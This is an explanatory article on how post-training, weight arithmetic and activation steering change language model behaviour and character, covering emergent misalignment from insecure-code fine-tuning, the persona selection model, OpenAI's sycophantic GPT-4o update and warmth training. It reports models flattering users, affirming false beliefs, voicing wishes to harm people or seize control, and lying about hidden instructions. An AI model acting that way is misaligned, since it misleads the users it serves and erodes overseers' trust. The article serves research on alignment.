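# Strengthening, weakening and smoothing language model behaviours after training, and what this does to model character

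## What it means to strengthen, weaken or smooth a model's behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic turn these networks into assistants that are polite, informative and unwilling to help with crimes. A developer may then want one of an assistant's behaviours to occur more often, less often or more evenly, and researchers have found several ways to do this without building a new model. These methods often work, but they also tend to change other things about the model, sometimes things that nobody had connected with the targeted behaviour.

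Take an assistant that is too agreeable. It gives up correct answers when a user objects, and it praises weak essays. A developer who wants it less agreeable can write new training examples, in which the assistant politely holds its ground, and train the model further on them. The developer can also do arithmetic directly on the model's weights, the stored numbers that training produced. Or the developer can leave the weights alone and adjust the activations, which are the temporary numbers that the network computes while it processes a particular text. (A written instruction not to flatter is cheaper than any of these, but it lasts only as long as it stays in the prompt.)

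### How training produces an assistant

A model's weights, usually billions of numbers, determine how it turns input text into a prediction, and they stay fixed while people use the model. Its activations are the numbers it computes as it processes a text, so they differ with every text. At each layer, each word or word fragment has its own list of several thousand activations, which the next layer takes as input. A steering vector is a list of the same length that a developer adds to these activations to shift the model's behaviour in a chosen direction.

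Pre-training first adjusts a model's weights so that it predicts the next piece of text in books, news articles, computer code and forum conversations. The resulting base model will continue any document but has no settled role. Post-training is all the training that follows. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer supplies requests with good answers and adjusts the weights to make such answers more probable. In preference training, a person or another model marks the better of two answers, and training raises its probability relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests or a second model trained to imitate human preferences.

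Developers can post-train a model without changing every weight by using an adapter, a small trained addition that they can attach, scale or remove. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a large table of weights $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, giving $W + BA$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains nearly 16.8 million numbers, while two thin tables of width 32 together contain 262,144.

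### Behaviour, trait, character and persona

Suppose the assistant correctly answers that 7 × 8 is 56, the user insists on 54, and the assistant apologises and agrees. Apologising when it was right is a behaviour, something a model observably does in a certain kind of situation. If the same model also praises weak essays and drops sensible medical cautions as soon as a user sounds irritated, these behaviours suggest a trait, a tendency that shows in many different behaviours. Here the trait is agreeableness. The model's character is its whole pattern of traits, values and manner across situations, including its agreeableness, honesty, caution and sense of humour. A persona is a particular character the model can take on. If instructed to play a gruff chess coach, the same model, with the same weights, may keep insisting on 56. The default assistant is also a persona, the one the model takes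 on when nobody asks for another.

Some developers write down the character they want a model to have. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its assistant, Claude, but says Claude's actual behaviour might not always match. Experiments can only measure the character a model shows.

That character also varies across settings. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) analysed 300,000 real conversations and reduced the values Claude expressed to four axes. An axis might run from emotional warmth to rigour, for example. The study then compared Claude's position on each axis across models and languages. A trait in this sense is a position that can shift with the context, so an average alone describes it badly.

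### Frequency, intensity and variance

Strengthening (or condensing) a behaviour means making it more frequent or more intense, and weakening (or diluting) it means making it less so. Suppose an assistant gives in to half of all mistaken objections. Its agreeableness becomes less frequent if it later gives in to only a tenth of them, and less intense if it gives in as often but with a short "you may be right" instead of three sentences of apology. The similar term "data dilution" refers to a method of mixing harmless examples into harmful training data.

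Smoothing a behaviour means making it vary less across contexts, turns of a conversation or repeated samples of an answer. The invented figures below show how often two models drop a correct answer when a user objects.

| Topic | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 20% | 0% |
| History | 20% | 0% |
| Law | 20% | 0% |
| Cooking | 20% | 10% |
| Medicine | 20% | 90% |
| Average | 20% | 20% |
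| Standard deviation (percentage points) | 0 | 35 |

The two models are equally agreeable on average, but Model B is firm on most topics and useless on medicine. Smoothing could turn Model B into Model A, which would make it much better on medicine but worse on arithmetic, history and law. Smoothing is worthwhile only if it produces a level of agreeableness that the developer wants.

If a model shows a behaviour with probability $p$, the variance of that yes-or-no outcome between samples is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.16 when $p$ is 20% and 0.25 when $p$ is 50%. Strengthening a rare behaviour therefore makes repeated answers less consistent, even if nothing else about the model has changed. Graded scores don't tie variance to frequency in this way, at least away from the ends of the scale.

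Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had language models play 100 personas and answer 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times each. They then fine-tuned the models on code with security flaws and repeated the test. Their measure of consistency, the inverse of the average standard deviation across repetitions, fell by 75% on average, which corresponds to roughly a fourfold rise in spread. Fine-tuning on secure code also reduced consistency, by 60%, so most of the loss occurred with either kind of fine-tuning. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, however, large swings appeared almost only after training on flawed code. The ten answers to a question ranged over four points or more in 109 of 3,000 persona-question pairs, compared with 2 after training on secure code and none before fine-tuning.

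### Emergent misalignment: the insecure-code experiment

Flawed code became a standard test material because of a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues. They took 6,000 requests for help with Python, paired each with an answer containing a security vulnerability, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the pairs. Nothing in the data concerned violence, politics or the place of AI in the world, but the fine-tuned model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code and expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data.

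According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), emergent misalignment was strongest in GPT-4o and Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and training on secure code did not produce it. Neither did training on insecure code with an educational framing. This second control is more informative about the cause, because the answers still contained vulnerabilities but the apparent reason for writing them was different.

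The finding has held up in replications. Costa and Vicente asked four models eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had GPT-4o score the answers for alignment from 0 to 100. Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered GPT-4.1's score from 93.3 to 41.9 and GPT-4o's from 93.2 to 67.7, while fine-tuning on secure code left both nearly unchanged. In Alibaba's Qwen3, however, secure code lowered the score from 93.1 to 82.1, and insecure code lowered it to 61.0. Part of Qwen3's drop therefore came from the fine-tuning itself, so comparing the insecure-code model only with the original would overstate the effect of the insecure code.

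Fine-tuning on data other than code can also produce broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) generated wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on one field at a time. Every set of wrong advice produced broad misalignment, while the matching sets of correct advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

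Wang and colleagues found about as much emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training as in one that had, which suggests that the effect doesn't come merely from removing safety training. They also produced it in o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, through reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. A reward score carries far less information than thousands of written examples, so they took this result as a hint that the training draws on something the model already represents.

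### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, February 2026) proposes that post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that a network learns to simulate in pre-training. These include real people, fictional characters and robots from films. The network learns to simulate them because continuing a text often requires some model of the people in it. For example, to continue a story in which a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, the network needs some model of what each of them believes and wants.

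In its more formal version, *the persona selection model* starts from a probability distribution over personas, which contains many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. A training example, with input $x$ and output $y$, acts as evidence. Hypotheses under which the Assistant would answer $x$ with $y$ gain weight and the rest lose it, much as in Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{persona} \mid x, y) \propto P(\text{persona}) \times P(y \mid x, \text{persona})$$

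Suppose, for illustration, that the Assistant is well-meaning with probability 98% and malicious with probability 2%, and that a well-meaning programmer writes insecure code 2% of the time and a malicious one 60%. One insecure answer raises the probability of malice from 2% to 38%, and a second raises it to 95%. If the user had asked for insecure code to teach a class, both programmers would have written it, so the answer would not have changed the probabilities. The account explains the educational control this way, and also why an inoculation prompt, a training instruction that requests the bad behaviour, can prevent that behaviour from spreading. Fine-tuning does not actually calculate these probabilities, and Marks and colleagues consider strictly equating it with conditioning somewhat too strong for the evidence.

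To predict side effects, a developer can ask what sort of character would give this answer to this request, and expect the model to acquire the rest of that character. After Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it described the United States as having 38 states, as if it were still the nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues consider a company that wants its assistant to keep hidden instructions confidential. The company could train the assistant to reply that it does not know the instructions, or that it cannot share them. Both replies keep the secret, but the first is a lie, and Marks and colleagues expect training on it to make the assistant more willing to lie elsewhere. By the same reasoning, a developer who uses curt contradictions to train a model to be less agreeable risks making it rude, since such replies fit a rude character at least as well as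 a candid expert.

On this account, post-training still leaves a distribution, and the conversation so far can shift it further. Behaviour should therefore vary between contexts. Smoothing would mean narrowing the distribution or making it less sensitive to context.

Marks and colleagues draw some of their evidence from odd behaviour. When explaining why humans crave sugar, Claude writes of "our ancestors". When the researchers started a reply for one Claude model with a mention of its secret goal, the model continued with making paperclips. This is a stock motive in stories of AI takeover, and no company is likely to have rewarded it in training. These cases suggest a persona, but a model could have picked up such phrases without one.

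Evidence from inside the networks is stronger. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features, and found one they named the "toxic persona". In pre-training text, it responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the activations of an ordinary GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from misaligned versions suppressed the misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues steered single features in four open models and induced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for the source of these features, they retrieved recurring narratives about villains and domination. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that trait directions taken from early in pre-training still steered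 the finished model.

Post-training still matters when it selects among behaviours the base model already has. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers tried to put desired values into a persona during pre-training. After pre-training, the model scored 52.1% on a test of those values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the benefit appeared only after post-training. Not everything carries over from the base model, either. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the internal direction separating true from false statements was nearly the same before and after post-training, but the direction for refusing harmful requests differed.

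Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. At one extreme, the network is a neutral simulator and all the goals belong to the Assistant. At the other, the network has alien goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. In between, they imagine a simple "router" that switches personas to serve a goal that no single persona holds, such as keeping users engaged. In one test, they wrote a user message announcing a coin flip, with a pleasant task for heads and a harmful one for tails, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete the user's sentence. The model gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%, and the tilt recurred across variants, while the base model typically stayed near even. This result is awkward because the Assistant's preferences had affected text written as the user, but they think several of the rival pictures can accommodate it. They also expect that much heavier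 post-training could make the account less useful, though they had not noticed this during 2025. Predicting the effects of training is still a research aim. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) lists anticipating how training will shape alignment among the reasons Anthropic needs to study its models' internals.

Two later results complicate the account. Costa and Vicente argue from their questionnaires that harmful fine-tuning both selects a darker character and damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. They call this damage persona-model collapse. *Story Imprinting* (2026) concerns what counts as evidence about the Assistant. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about human advisers. In 100 of them, the adviser responds to an insult with subtly harmful advice. Afterwards the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations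 with a rude user and in none with a polite one. When trained on only the benign stories, it gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with a rude user.

A persona account can be extended to explain a spiteful adviser, but it has more trouble with another experiment in *Story Imprinting*. In that experiment's stories, helpful characters start talking about bees when someone tells them not to do something, and dismissive characters start talking about crows. No familiar type of person does either. The two quirks were swapped between the groups in half the runs. The Assistant picked up the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' quirk in about 10%. The researchers suggest that the network matches its internal state in a conversation to similar states from training and reproduces what came next. If so, an assistant can pick up side effects from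 any character who resembles it, even when the stories contain no AI and no human type combines the behaviours involved.

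## When an assistant became too agreeable: GPT-4o and training for warmth

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update accidentally made the model much more agreeable. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two accounts of the mistake. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* called the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means affirming what users say or feel whether or not they are right.

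### How small changes added up

In the year after GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For each update, the company tests many small changes to post-training separately, then combines them in one model. The changes tested for the April update included some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal to reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

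OpenAI's reinforcement learning draws on several reward signals at once. They cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects what the model learns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a primary signal scores a candid answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.6, while a signal based on user ratings scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the primary signal has weight $w$, the total reward is

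$$R = w\,r_{\text{primary}} + (1-w)\,r_{\text{ratings}}$$

and the candid answer wins whenever $w$ is above 0.625. Now suppose $w$ starts at 0.9 and three separate changes each lower it by 0.1. Any one of them alone leaves the candid answer well ahead, by 0.80 to 0.66. All three together put the flattering answer ahead, by 0.72 to 0.70, and a developer who tests the changes one at a time will never see this happen.

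OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's first account had simply blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The two explanations are compatible, since a thumbs-up records how a user feels about one answer, usually long before anyone knows whether the advice was good.

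OpenAI presented all this as its early assessment. Neither account reports an experiment in which the company retrained the model without one of the changes, so any estimate of how much the ratings signal contributed to the problem is an informed guess.

### Why OpenAI released it

Before a launch, OpenAI tests each candidate model on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The April model generally did well on these offline tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. Company researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users seeking help to do harm, whereas a sycophantic model can harm a user who means well.

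OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who received the new model seemed to like it. This was weaker evidence than it looked, because a model that had learned to flatter users would be expected to do well. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the test partly measured the same approval that the new reward signal had trained the model to win.

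The best warning came from OpenAI's least formal check, in which experienced staff chat with each candidate model, which the company calls "vibe checks". Some of these staff said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they didn't name sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

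The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, in response to complaints and internal signals, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation. This reduced the problem within hours but did not change the model's weights. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

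In its second account, OpenAI said it would treat personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B results looked good. It was adding sycophancy tests to the launch process, planned an optional early trial phase for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle changes. It had not announced the April update in advance, because it expected users to find it minor. In its first account, OpenAI had also promised to let users choose from several default personalities, because it believed no single default could suit so many people.

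### Five models fine-tuned to be warmer

The April update changed too many things at once for anyone to tell which of them made the model sycophantic. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested one possible cause, training for warmth, on its own. They defined warmth as the degree to which a model's answers lead users to infer good intentions, and asked whether training for it makes a model less accurate. They had reason to expect it would, because people often soften hard truths or tell white lies to protect a relationship, so warm language in human writing probably tends to appear alongside accommodating behaviour.

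For the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), researchers took 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 model replies, from about 100,000 that ChatGPT users had donated. They balanced the sample across factual, technical, creative and advice requests, refusals and other conversations. GPT-4o then rewrote every reply in a warmer style. Under the instructions given in the preprint, it had to keep every fact and add little length, but express empathy, offer reassurance, validate the user's feelings and write as if to a trusted friend.

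Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned five models on these rewritten conversations: two sizes of Meta's Llama (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o. The four open models received LoRA adapters of rank 8. To measure warmth, they used GPT-2, a small older model, to calculate how much more probable a text is after words like "My friend said" than after words like "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply over the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested the models after the second pass. Human raters also found the fine-tuned models' answers warmer.

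The tests consisted of general trivia, questions that invite common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions, with 500 items each except for the conspiracy set, which has 125. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the test. After warmth training the error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. A regression that controlled for model and test put the average rise at 7.4 points. (The paper's abstract speaks of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the average for plain questions.)

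The researchers then added remarks to the same questions. In one example, a user says they feel down, asks whether the Earth is flat and adds that they think it is. The original model corrects them, while the warm model sympathises and tells them they are right. The figures below compare each warm model with its original version on the same kind of message.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
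|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| A remark about high or low stakes | 7.4 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotional remark | 12.1 |

The user's anger, happiness or closeness to the model made no significant difference to the gap. Sadness widened it by 60%, even though a sad user who states no belief gives the model nothing to agree with.

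Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief, but they were also less accurate when the user stated no false belief. In the analysis that found a gap of 12.1 points for false beliefs with emotion, the gap for plain questions was 6.8 points, so the added remarks account for only about 5 of the 12 points. Warmth training therefore made the models less accurate in general and also more sycophantic in the strict sense, meaning more likely to give up a correct answer when the user stated a wrong one.

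Standard tests showed almost none of this. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on a broad knowledge test and on school mathematics, except for the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests at similar rates to the originals. A company that relied on such tests would probably have approved the warm models, as OpenAI approved its April update.

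### What the colder models rule out

As with the insecure-code models, some of the damage could have come from fine-tuning itself. To test this, Ibrahim and colleagues had the same replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral) and fine-tuned three of the five models on them. The cold models' error rates changed by anything from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions.

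This comparison shows that fine-tuning on these conversations, or having GPT-4o restyle the replies, was not enough by itself to cause the damage. Answer length does not explain it either. The warm models wrote shorter answers than the originals (734 characters on average against 877), and shorter answers contained slightly more errors, but errors still rose by 7.0 points after the researchers adjusted for length.

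The control has gaps. The smallest Llama and Mistral-Small had no cold version. The researchers used identical settings for warm and cold training of the open models, but cold training of GPT-4o was unstable, so they lowered its learning rate. Part of the difference between the warm and cold versions of GPT-4o could come from that change. They also checked only 50 of the rewritten messages by hand to confirm that they kept their meaning.

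A harder problem is that the warm and cold replies differ in more than warmth, as Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge. The rewriting instructions called for validation and reassurance, and a model trained on thousands of replies that validate feelings may learn to validate claims as well. A doctor can be kind and still frank without writing such replies. The researchers also gave three of the original models the warmth instructions as a system prompt, without fine-tuning, and found similar but smaller and less consistent losses. The largest, when users stated false beliefs, were 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for the larger Llama. This makes it less likely that the effect is peculiar to fine-tuning, but it doesn't separate warmth from validation, because the instructions were the same.

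The experiment gives good evidence that one common recipe for warmth makes models less accurate and more sycophantic. The size of the effect may differ in a current assistant, because the five models date from 2024, companies use more elaborate training than this, and real users may seldom combine a personal disclosure, an emotional remark and a factual question in one message. The effect could be larger in a companion app, which would probably be trained on more intimate conversations than the ordinary ones the researchers used.

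The April incident is much weaker evidence for the link between warmth and sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues cite it as a sign that the trade-off already affects deployed products, but OpenAI's accounts describe a different cause. The company rewarded what users approved of, and users may approve of both friendliness and flattery. If so, both would increase without either causing the other. The incident is better evidence that training on approval strengthens sycophancy, although OpenAI offers only a diagnosis, without a controlled test.

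Neither case shows that a warm model has to be sycophantic. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, but leave open whether this would work. The persona selection model gives some reason for hope, since training on examples of a friend who says "I'm sorry you're having a hard week, but the Earth is round" should select a different character than training on examples of a friend who only reassures.

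### How users react when a familiar personality changes

A developer who makes an assistant less agreeable must also consider the people who liked it as it was. On 6 and 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many complained that the new model was cold and that the rapport they had built was gone. One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that it was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days the company brought GPT-4o back as an option.

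Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes a study of such reactions by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues. They analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about ChatGPT and Replika, an AI companion app, and compared the 30 days before a major update with the 30 days after it. After the switch to GPT-5, the share of negative posts about ChatGPT rose from 20% to 33%. After Replika's February 2023 update, which removed erotic role play, the share of negative posts about Replika rose from 13% to 38%. Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among the posts that expressed such loss, about 20% on the Replika forums and 15% on the ChatGPT forums also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

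These are words in public posts, not clinical assessments. People who post on such forums are likely to be unusually heavy users, and De Freitas expects them to react more strongly than the average person. The before-and-after design also can't show which part of an update upset people. The cause is fairly clear for Replika, where one feature was removed and the companion began to answer advances with "let's change the subject". It is less clear for GPT-5, which was a new model with different abilities as well as a different manner.

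The earlier paper *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) proposes that users grieve because they no longer recognise the companion as the same individual. People judge whether someone is still the same person mainly by their moral character and personality, so a change in either should hurt more than the loss of an ordinary feature. In the paper's survey, active Replika users reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend. About seven weeks after the Italian data protection authority issued the order that led to the update, Replika's owner let users who had joined before February return to the old version.

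Other research also found that opinion worsened after the switch to GPT-5, for mixed reasons. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, examined 668,063 Reddit posts about several companies' models. Around the release of GPT-5, the share of positive posts fell by 3.5 percentage points and the share of negative ones rose by 10.3, the worst result for any OpenAI release in their data. Negative posts about OpenAI had been growing more common for three years, but only by about 0.12 points a week, too slowly to explain the jump. People complained about losing a companion, and also about broken writing and coding routines. Opinion partly recovered with GPT-5.1, mostly because of fewer complaints rather than more praise.

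Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, read 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #Keep4o on X between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, about 13% described dependence on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so these shares describe a small group of campaigners. Lai also found that posts about losing the choice of model tended to frame their demands as users' rights, and argues that the way OpenAI imposed the change helped turn private disappointment into a protest. A larger analysis, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), found similar concerns. Its biggest group of posts, 17,335 or about 30% of those that could be classified, was about people's experiences with GPT-4o and their trust in OpenAI's response.

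In October 2025 Altman announced a version of ChatGPT whose personality would be closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that he said ChatGPT should act like a friend if a user wants it to. This gives users a choice, which many of the protesters had asked for. It also brings back the risk that Ibrahim and colleagues measured, because they too specified the manner of a trusted friend in their rewriting instructions. Their warm models made the most extra errors with sad users, who may be among those most likely to want ChatGPT to act like a friend.

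OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o. It set the final shutdown for 13 February, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. Users protested again, and many said that the newer models had lost their empathy.

Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested that complaint in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. They ran GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini through 14 scripted conversations about topics such as grief, panic attacks and self-harm, five times each. An LLM judge (a language model used as a scorer) rated all 2,100 replies on scales from 1 to 10. Average empathy was 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis, averaging 9.20 against GPT-4o's 8.41. In a scenario about a minor who self-harms, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for crisis recognition in the early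 turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. GPT-5-mini was worse at holding back advice that it should have left to professionals, averaging 9.28 against GPT-4o's 9.70.

Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy, but their experiment is too weak to support this. The scoring tool belongs to their own company, and they didn't test the full GPT-5 that had replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. They also instructed every model to be warm, which would hide a difference in how warm the models are by default. The protesters were describing the default personality, and they could be right about it even if GPT-5-mini can sound just as caring when instructed to.

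## Scaling the weight changes that carry a personality trait

When OpenAI withdrew its April update to GPT-4o, it put the previous model back whole. A developer who has a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning has more choices than that. The difference between the two sets of weights is only a long list of numbers, so the developer can add half of it to the old weights, add double, or subtract it. The formula is

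$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights of a model, the bracket contains the weight difference, and $\alpha$ is the scaling coefficient. "Base" here means whatever model the fine-tuning started from, which in the experiments below is usually a finished assistant. Suppose fine-tuning moves one particular weight from 0.500 to 0.530. The formula then gives these values for it:

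| $\alpha$ | New weight | Resulting model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | The original |
| 0.5 | 0.515 | Halfway to the fine-tuned model |
| 1 | 0.530 | The fine-tuned model |
| 2 | 0.560 | Twice as far as training went |
| −1 | 0.470 | The same distance in the opposite direction |

Ilharco and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 as task arithmetic. They called the weight difference a task vector, and added it to give a model an ability or subtracted it to take one away. Once the difference has been computed, changing $\alpha$ takes no further training.

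A network's output does not generally change in proportion to its weights, so nothing guarantees that half of the difference will produce half of the behaviour. Over a small enough range, though, almost any smooth function is close to a straight line. Write $\varphi$ for the weight difference and $f(x;\theta)$ for some score of the model's response to a text $x$, such as the log-probability of a rude answer. Then

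$$f(x;\theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\varphi) \approx f(x;\theta_{\text{base}}) + \alpha\,\varphi \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_{\text{base}})$$

where the last factor lists how quickly the score changes with each weight. If this approximation holds, the effect grows in proportion to $\alpha$, the effects of two weight differences add up, and subtraction is the mirror image of addition. Any of this can fail when the changes are large, and only experiments can show how large is too large.

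### Ten fine-tuned personalities

In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) applied the formula to the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant from Meta with 8 billion weights, separately on ten sets of 10,000 dialogues. Each trait had one set expressing a high level of it and one expressing a low level. They then subtracted the original weights from those of each fine-tuned model to get ten weight differences, which they call personality vectors. Each fine-tuning run took about 40 minutes on two graphics processors.

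To measure the traits, they interviewed each model using the 44 items of a standard personality inventory and had GPT-4o score the answers from 1 to 5. On a sample of 400 answers, GPT-4o's scores had an average correlation of 0.92 with human raters' scores.

The original Llama scored 2.80 for extraversion. The model fine-tuned on highly extraverted dialogues scored 4.48, and the one fine-tuned on introverted dialogues scored 1.95. Sun and colleagues then added each of the ten vectors to the original at 20 strengths, with $\alpha$ ranging from 0.1 to 2.0. Across these 200 models, the correlation between $\alpha$ and the score for the matching trait was above 0.9. They could set agreeableness between 1.1 and 4.9. Another method, which amplifies or suppresses individual neurons, only covered 3.0 to 4.2.

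The scores rise steadily with $\alpha$, as the correlation of 0.9 shows, but they can't keep rising in equal steps because the scale stops at 5. The extraversion vector adds 1.68 points at $\alpha = 1$, and doubling that gain would take the score to 6.16. How far a score can move also depends on where the model starts. Llama already scored 4.24 for agreeableness, so at $\alpha = 1$ the high-agreeableness vector added only 0.45 points, while the low-agreeableness vector subtracted 2.91.

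Raising $\alpha$ past 1 made both the models' questionnaire scores and their writing more extreme. When asked to describe itself, the model with the low-agreeableness vector at $\alpha = 1$ wrote that it cared only about people who could help it achieve its goal. At $\alpha = 2$, it wrote "you're just a pawn in my game" and that it would discard the reader like trash.

The vectors also worked on other models fine-tuned from the same Llama model. When Sun and colleagues added the high-extraversion vector to a version trained for Korean, its extraversion score rose from 3.15 to 4.44, although the vector came from English dialogues. The low-extraversion vector reduced the score only slightly, to 3.00. A version trained to play Beethoven rose from 2.4 to 3.9, and when asked whether it was sometimes shy, the modified model replied, "Shy? Me? I am not shy." But Sun and colleagues had added 1.4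 times the extraversion vector and kept only 60% of the Beethoven weight difference, so some of the rise may come from reducing that difference.

A single vector did not noticeably harm the model's ability to follow instructions at any strength up to 2. Sun and colleagues also compared activations in the original and fine-tuned models. These diverged in the deeper layers on personality questions but stayed much the same on school mathematics. When the original model was prompted to adopt the trait, its activations closely resembled those of the fine-tuned model. Sun and colleagues infer that the vectors bring out traits Llama could already express, much as the persona selection model would predict. None of these checks covers honesty or willingness to do harm, although the insecure-code experiments give reason to look for side effects there.

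### Adding five traits at once

To give a model a whole personality, Sun and colleagues added five vectors together, one for each trait. Each trait could be set high or low, giving 32 combinations. They built each combination at four strengths, with coefficients from 0.1 to 0.4 per vector, because the model followed instructions less well once the five coefficients summed to more than 2. With the vectors combined, the average correlation between the intended strength of a trait and its score was about 0.58.

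They explain the fall by overlap between the vectors. A common measure of overlap is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites:

$$\cos(\varphi_a,\varphi_b) = \frac{\varphi_a \cdot \varphi_b}{\lVert\varphi_a\rVert\,\lVert\varphi_b\rVert}$$

Two random vectors with billions of entries would have a similarity very close to 0. The personality vectors had similarities above 0.3, even though some of them are supposed to be opposites. All ten came from fine-tuning on the same kind of chatty, emotional dialogue, so each presumably contains a shared part $s$ along with a part $t_i$ that belongs to its own trait. Adding five of them at strength 0.4 gives

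$$0.4\sum_{i=1}^{5}(s + t_i) = 2s + 0.4\sum_{i=1}^{5} t_i$$

The model gets each trait at less than half strength and the shared dialogue style at double strength, which may be why its ability to follow instructions began to decline at about this point.

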